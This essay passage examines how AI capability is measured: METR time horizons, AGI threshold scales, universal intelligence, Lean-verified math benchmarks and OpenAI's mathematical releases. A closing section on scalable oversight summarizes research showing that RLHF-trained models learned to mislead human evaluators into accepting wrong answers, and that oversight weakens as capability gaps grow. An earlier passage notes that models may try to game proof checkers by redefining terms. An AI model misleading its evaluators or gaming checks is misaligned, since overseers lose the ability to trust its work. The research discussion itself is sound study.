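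That goal is also unusually easy for companies to train for. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success may be unclear for months. The easiest tasks to score are therefore often the easiest to improve at, and a scale built from them may overstate progress elsewhere.

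METR acknowledges these limits. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers. He points out that the original tasks involved no other people or agents, rarely required careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalized mistakes.

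OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a follow-up to the company's September post, reports how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Their success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

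Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Mythos Preview. METR times people who are new to a project, who take longer than people who already know it, so the same work would count as longer on METR's scale. Also, not all of OpenAI's agents ran on the strongest model available anywhere. These differences might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the gap is at least sevenfold even in October.

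The growth rate again depends on the required reliability. In this rough fit, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon only rises from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% figures are well outside the range of the data, so they could be badly wrong. They are consistent with Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. Naam concludes that the charts are misleading about both present abilities and future growth. He gives strong evidence against using METR's numbers to forecast performance on office work. That evidence doesn't show that the numbers are wrong for METR's own tasks, and OpenAI's 50% results improved quickly.

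### From a scale to rungs

None of these scales has rungs until someone draws lines on it. Przemyslaw Chojecki has proposed a set of lines, including one for AGI. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, grades systems on ten axes, among them planning, memory, use of tools and the ability to improve themselves. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and a system reaches a level only if it passes every required gate:

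| Axis | "Baby AGI" | "Full AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Use of tools | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Self-revision | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coordination | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy about the world | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Output for the cost | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The tenth axis, physical action, is optional. A system must also show that it can keep working for a period without human repairs and can find and use a new kind of tool. Because a system must pass every gate, it can't make up for a lack of lasting memory by doing well elsewhere, as it could with a score out of 100.

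An evaluator can measure a system's planning score, but can't establish by measurement that 0.90 is the right threshold for AGI. Chojecki calls the thresholds defaults that particular fields may tighten over time. If he lowered the planning threshold to 0.85, a system that scored 0.88 and passed everything else would count as a full AGI without any change in its abilities. He could also have called the lower level AGI and given the higher one another name without changing any test result.

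The scores themselves also depend on choices. Chojecki converts a raw result r to the 0–1 scale with two reference points, a lower one L and an upper one U:

score = (r − L) / (U − L)

The lower reference point, L, might be the result of a well-tuned language model, and the upper one, U, that of a team of experts. Suppose a system has a raw planning result of 0.72, with L at 0.20 and U at 0.80. Its score is 0.87, just short of the AGI gate. If the evaluators choose a slightly weaker team of experts, lowering U to 0.75, the score rises to 0.95 and the system passes. If they instead keep U at 0.80 and raise L to 0.50 because ordinary language models have improved, the score falls to 0.73. Chojecki requires the reference points to stay fixed while a leaderboard runs, which makes comparisons within that period fair but doesn't settle which points to choose.

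The text and the table set different generality requirements for full AGI. The text requires a system to match human professionals in *all* families of tasks, while the table requires a generality score of 0.90. If there are twenty families and the score is the share in which the system succeeds, a system that succeeds in eighteen meets the table's requirement but not the text's.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) gives a more general version of the scheme, with a threshold for each family of tasks at each level but no numerical values. A system's score in a family is its lowest result on any test that evaluators include, so adding a test can lower the score but never raise it. The top level, labelled AGI, requires sustained improvement without human help. The two papers define the top level somewhat differently, and neither places a real system on the scale by running the tests.

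A cut-off can rest on more than its author's preference. Part of Chojecki's scheme measures how much a system's capability rises for each unit of resources it spends on improving itself. A rate of zero means the system isn't improving, so the line between zero and a positive rate marks a real difference. For the AGI levels, though, the rate must exceed a constant that the evaluators choose and publish in advance. METR's expenditure horizon also has a meaningful boundary, because a manager who passes it would save money by hiring a person. METR chose cost as the criterion, but it finds the boundary by measurement.

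Evaluators could justify the 0.90 gates in a similar way, by testing whether systems above them can do work that systems just below them can't. One candidate is delivering finished projects at a cost competitive with a team of experts, which Chojecki's own criteria say a full AGI should do. If nearly every system that passed the gates could do this and nearly every system that missed them couldn't, that would be evidence for the thresholds. His experiments can't provide this evidence because they use synthetic data.

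Even a well-chosen line is hard to use when measurements are imprecise. Suppose a regulator required extra precautions once AI had doubled a company's rate of progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so the regulator couldn't use it to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the line. The regulator would need a rule for uncertain cases, such as requiring precautions unless the company can show it is below the line.

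## Grading systems that outperform every human

In Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues reserve the top level, artificial superintelligence, for a system that "outperforms 100% of humans". An evaluator can't tell whether a system meets this requirement without knowing how well the best human performs, and nobody knows that for most tasks.

### Finding the best human

Suppose a million people practise a skill, and a system outperforms everyone in a random sample of 1,000 of them. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free miles, up to 0.3 percent of practitioners, or 3,000 people, could still be better than the system, at 95 percent confidence. The chance that the sample includes the best practitioner is one in 1,000.

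Burnell and colleagues concede that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. To measure the uncertainty of an average, researchers often draw new samples from the data they already have and see how much the average changes. This works poorly for a maximum, because no new sample can contain anyone better than the best person in the original sample, and about 63 percent of the new samples contain that person. The maximum therefore seems to hardly vary, even though the best person in the population may be far better than the best person in the sample.

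Researchers could instead assume a shape for the distribution and extrapolate. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9. But some kinds of output are much more unequal. If the share of people who produce more than x falls in proportion to 1/x², the best of a million produces about 32 times as much as the best of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 has very few people in the far tail, so it provides little evidence about the tail's shape.

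Contests have already identified the best people at some tasks. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists. DeepMind had entered it in CASP, a contest in which research groups predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The leading groups took part, and their predictions could be checked against the laboratories' measurements. No such contest exists for calming an angry customer or deciding which research project to cancel.

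It is also unclear whether the line refers to individuals or teams. Morris and colleagues describe a level "that no human can match", which suggests individuals. No single engineer could design an airliner, so a system could be better at it than every engineer and still be much worse than an aircraft company.

### Above the human maximum

A human percentile can't distinguish between two systems that both outperform everyone. If the best human needs an hour for a task, a system that needs 50 minutes and one that needs one minute both outperform 100 percent of humans. Chess programs can be ranked by playing one another, but ranking systems this way requires rules for deciding the winner.

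Percentiles are even less useful for tasks that people can't do at all. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. A system that decoded one word in a hundred correctly would beat every unaided human but be nearly useless. Supermarket scanners already read barcodes better than any person. When every person scores zero, any higher score beats them all, so the pass mark has to depend on how the result will be used.

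### Definitions that go further

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He doesn't quantify "greatly", but he distinguishes three forms. The first does what a human mind can do, but much faster. The second combines many smaller intellects into a system that far outperforms any existing one. The third thinks better rather than faster, and Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. An evaluator could grade the first form by measuring its speed, but there is no unit for grading the third.

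The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does give an amount. It requires the gap between the system and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If m is the median professional's performance and b is the best human's, the threshold is

b + 2(b − m) = 3b − 2m

Defining a superintelligence as a system that beats the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median can separate two systems above the human maximum, but the threshold depends on the scale. Suppose the median programmer finishes a job in ten hours and the best in two. Measured in hours, the gap is eight, so a superintelligence would have to finish 16 hours sooner than the best programmer, which is impossible. Measured in jobs per hour, the median is 0.1 and the best is 0.5, so the threshold is 1.3 jobs per hour, or about 46 minutes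 per job. Measured in ratios, the best programmer is five times as fast as the median, so a superintelligence would have to apply that factor twice and be 25 times as fast as the best, finishing in just under five minutes. A system that took 20 minutes would be superintelligent on the second scale but not on the third.

The formula also triples any error in b. On the bell curve above, evaluators who treated the best of 1,000 people as the best human would set the threshold at 9.7 standard deviations above the median, instead of the 14.6 they would get by using the best of the whole million.

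### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that doesn't refer to humans. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ is its universal intelligence. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a market, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

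K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about 1/1,000,000. Simple environments count most, but an agent that can handle only those gets no credit for the others.

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" gives the most complete answer so far to what a system meant to do everything should be tested on. Its formula supplies the tasks and their weights. The scale also has a top, because AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had already described, gets the highest possible score. But nobody can build AIXI or calculate any other agent's score exactly.

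One reason is that no program can calculate K for every environment. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that searched through all environments until it found one with a complexity above a million bits, and then ran it. The second program, with the first included, might be only 50,000 bits long. But the shortest program for that environment is supposed to be more than a million bits long, which is a contradiction. In practice, finding a program for an environment shows that K is at most that program's length, but usually doesn't rule out a shorter one. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

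The score also depends on the *reference machine* that runs the programs, which is roughly the choice of programming language. For example, agent A might earn 0.9 in a maze and 0.1 in a trading game, while agent B earns 0.2 and 0.9. If the maze takes three bits to describe and trading takes six, these two environments add 0.114 to A's score and 0.039 to B's. On a machine where the maze takes six bits and trading takes three, they add 0.027 to A's score and 0.116 to B's, which puts B ahead on these environments.

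Program lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, so mathematicians often ignore the choice of machine. But a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", because a suitable machine can give almost any agent a very high or very low score.

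Legg and Joel Veness made the measure usable in 2011 by picking a very simple programming language and testing agents on randomly chosen programs written in it. Their test can compare agents at any level, including those above human. The choice of language determines what is tested, as the choice of tasks does in a benchmark, but it is harder to discuss because few people have an opinion about which language best represents the world.

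### Answers that are easier to check than to find

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors reportedly took him "three years of Sundays", but anyone can check them by hand in an afternoon. The check would be equally valid if a machine had found them.

Mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, can have the same property. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so people can verify a proof that they could not find or even follow. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses Lean to test AI systems on problems that no one had solved. Thomas Bloom runs a website on the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were open in August 2026, he chose problems that make up 68 conjectures. He included a problem only if a human could expect to publish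 a solution to it in a high-level journal.

A model has to prove or disprove the conjecture. Some earlier tests of this kind instead ask for an object, such as a graph with certain properties, and check it by computer. If no such object exists, no answer can pass. FrontierMath: Open Problems, one of these tests, estimates that this is true of 10 to 40 percent of its problems.

The checker is also designed to resist cheating, such as a model redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true. It compares the submission with Epoch AI's own copy of the conjecture and every definition the conjecture uses, rejects any extra assumptions and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

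Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and across all its attempts it resolved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
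| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, where each number is double the one before. Erdős conjectured that the largest of the n numbers in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 22 percent of 2^n. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

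Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each for less than $300, and Sol solved neither. A model as good as Astra would very probably have solved them too, so the repeated attempts make the evidence that Astra is better than Sol much stronger. Two successes against none would normally be weak evidence, because two equally good models could easily split that way. The test doesn't rank the other four models, which all scored zero.

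A failure is also harder to interpret than a success. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could therefore find a correct argument but still fail because it ran out of money while translating it.

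Solving an open problem also does not establish that a system outperforms every human at mathematics, since the problem may have stayed open because few people tried it. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques. He chose the 68 to avoid this, and most have had decades of attention, so the results are good evidence that Astra can sometimes solve problems that specialists had failed to solve. They are much weaker evidence of how often it could do so in other fields.

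*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, reports that 17 of the 68 problems already had solutions by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the same model produced the company's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

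According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 are verified and 216 are unverified. OpenAI warns that some of the unverified results could contain errors.

The warning was justified within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly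 serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

Seventeen of the 722 papers have known faults. That rate is low, but it comes from the first days of checking and can only rise. Hundreds of results arrived at once, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out that experts often need months or years to review a major one.

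The release is also hard to use as a measure of ability. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9 percent, but OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, and a family can contain several results. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. The Epoch AI test has far fewer successes, but its list of problems was public and fixed, so anyone can see the failures.

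### What a verified proof establishes

A Lean check shows that a proof is valid for the statement written in Lean. People still have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about, and whether the accompanying paper contains the same proof.

An OpenAI model worked on its Navier–Stokes solution for about 88 hours, then spent another 17 formalising and verifying it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. The code often has stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change than the corresponding results in the paper. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

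The problem may still have been solved. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team reported a mismatch of this kind, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the system deserves credit for the solution, but mathematicians who want to understand it have been reading the wrong document.

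A second case concerns the statement being proved. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework behind particle physics, which it described as part of a Millennium Prize problem. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who released the Lean code in November and the rest later. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence. He quotes the official problem description, which excludes that kind unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the committee's assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims.

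Woit is a harsh critic of the whole project, and the theorem could be valuable even if it doesn't count towards the prize. But the passage he quotes is a strong reason to doubt OpenAI's description, and the kernel's checks could not have settled whether that description was accurate. In Epoch AI's test, Bloom chose or reviewed each Lean statement before any model attempted it, whereas OpenAI supplied both the Yang–Mills statement and its proof. A statement fixed in advance is much like a mission specification, because it prevents the builder from choosing the requirements after seeing what the device can do.

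Lean doesn't measure originality or importance. Scientific American reports that experts think two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced for Astra in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to decide how significant each problem is in its other set of open problems.

Human referees can judge such qualities, but it takes a lot of expert work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of a project called First Proof, in which thirty experts reviewed 39 AI submissions on ten problems. Two or three referees read each submission and considered its novelty, presentation and citations as well as its correctness. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed. The contributors had already solved these problems without publishing the solutions, so the referees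 were judging work that people could do. Referees would also have to repeat the reviews for every new system.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

Most of what people might want from a superintelligence can't be checked the way the Lean kernel checks a proof. A government that adopts a plan to reduce child poverty may need ten years to see the effects. Even then, economists will disagree about what would have happened without the plan, and voters will disagree about whether the result was worth the cost.

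Track records take a long time to build. If one adviser's recommendations work out 60 percent of the time and another's 55 percent, an evaluator would need about 1,500 recommendations from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A country that made ten major decisions a year would need 150 years to collect that many from one adviser, and both advisers would probably be obsolete long before then.

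Some researchers study how to help a weaker judge assess a stronger system, and whether such help works. In one method, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and the judge chooses between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read, though they could quote passages to the judge as evidence. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with a debate and 60 percent without one. When weaker AI models judged, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

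This is a large improvement, but the judges lacked only information, which a quotation can supply. Someone judging a superintelligent strategist might read every relevant document and still not understand its reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but the results were mixed on tasks where the judge and the debaters had the same information.

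Help also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, rating both on a scale like the one used in chess. They estimated that an overseer rated 400 points below the system would succeed about 52 percent of the time in debates, but only 9 to 14 percent of the time in three other games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code.

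Training a system on human approval can also make its errors harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models this way, then asked people to assess their answers within a few minutes. They found that the training made the models more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and by 18 on programming tasks. If evaluators had used approval as the grade, the models would have seemed to improve.

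In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell when the judges were wrong. They can test a judging method this way on harder and harder questions, up to the limit of what people can verify. Beyond that limit, they have to assume the method keeps working.

An evaluator can still check parts of a strategy. A plan for a new port might include a forecast of next year's traffic, a calculation of the load on the quay and a claim about what a competitor has already built. The evaluator could check each of these and reject a planner who kept getting them wrong. Two planners could pass every such check and still disagree about whether to build the port.
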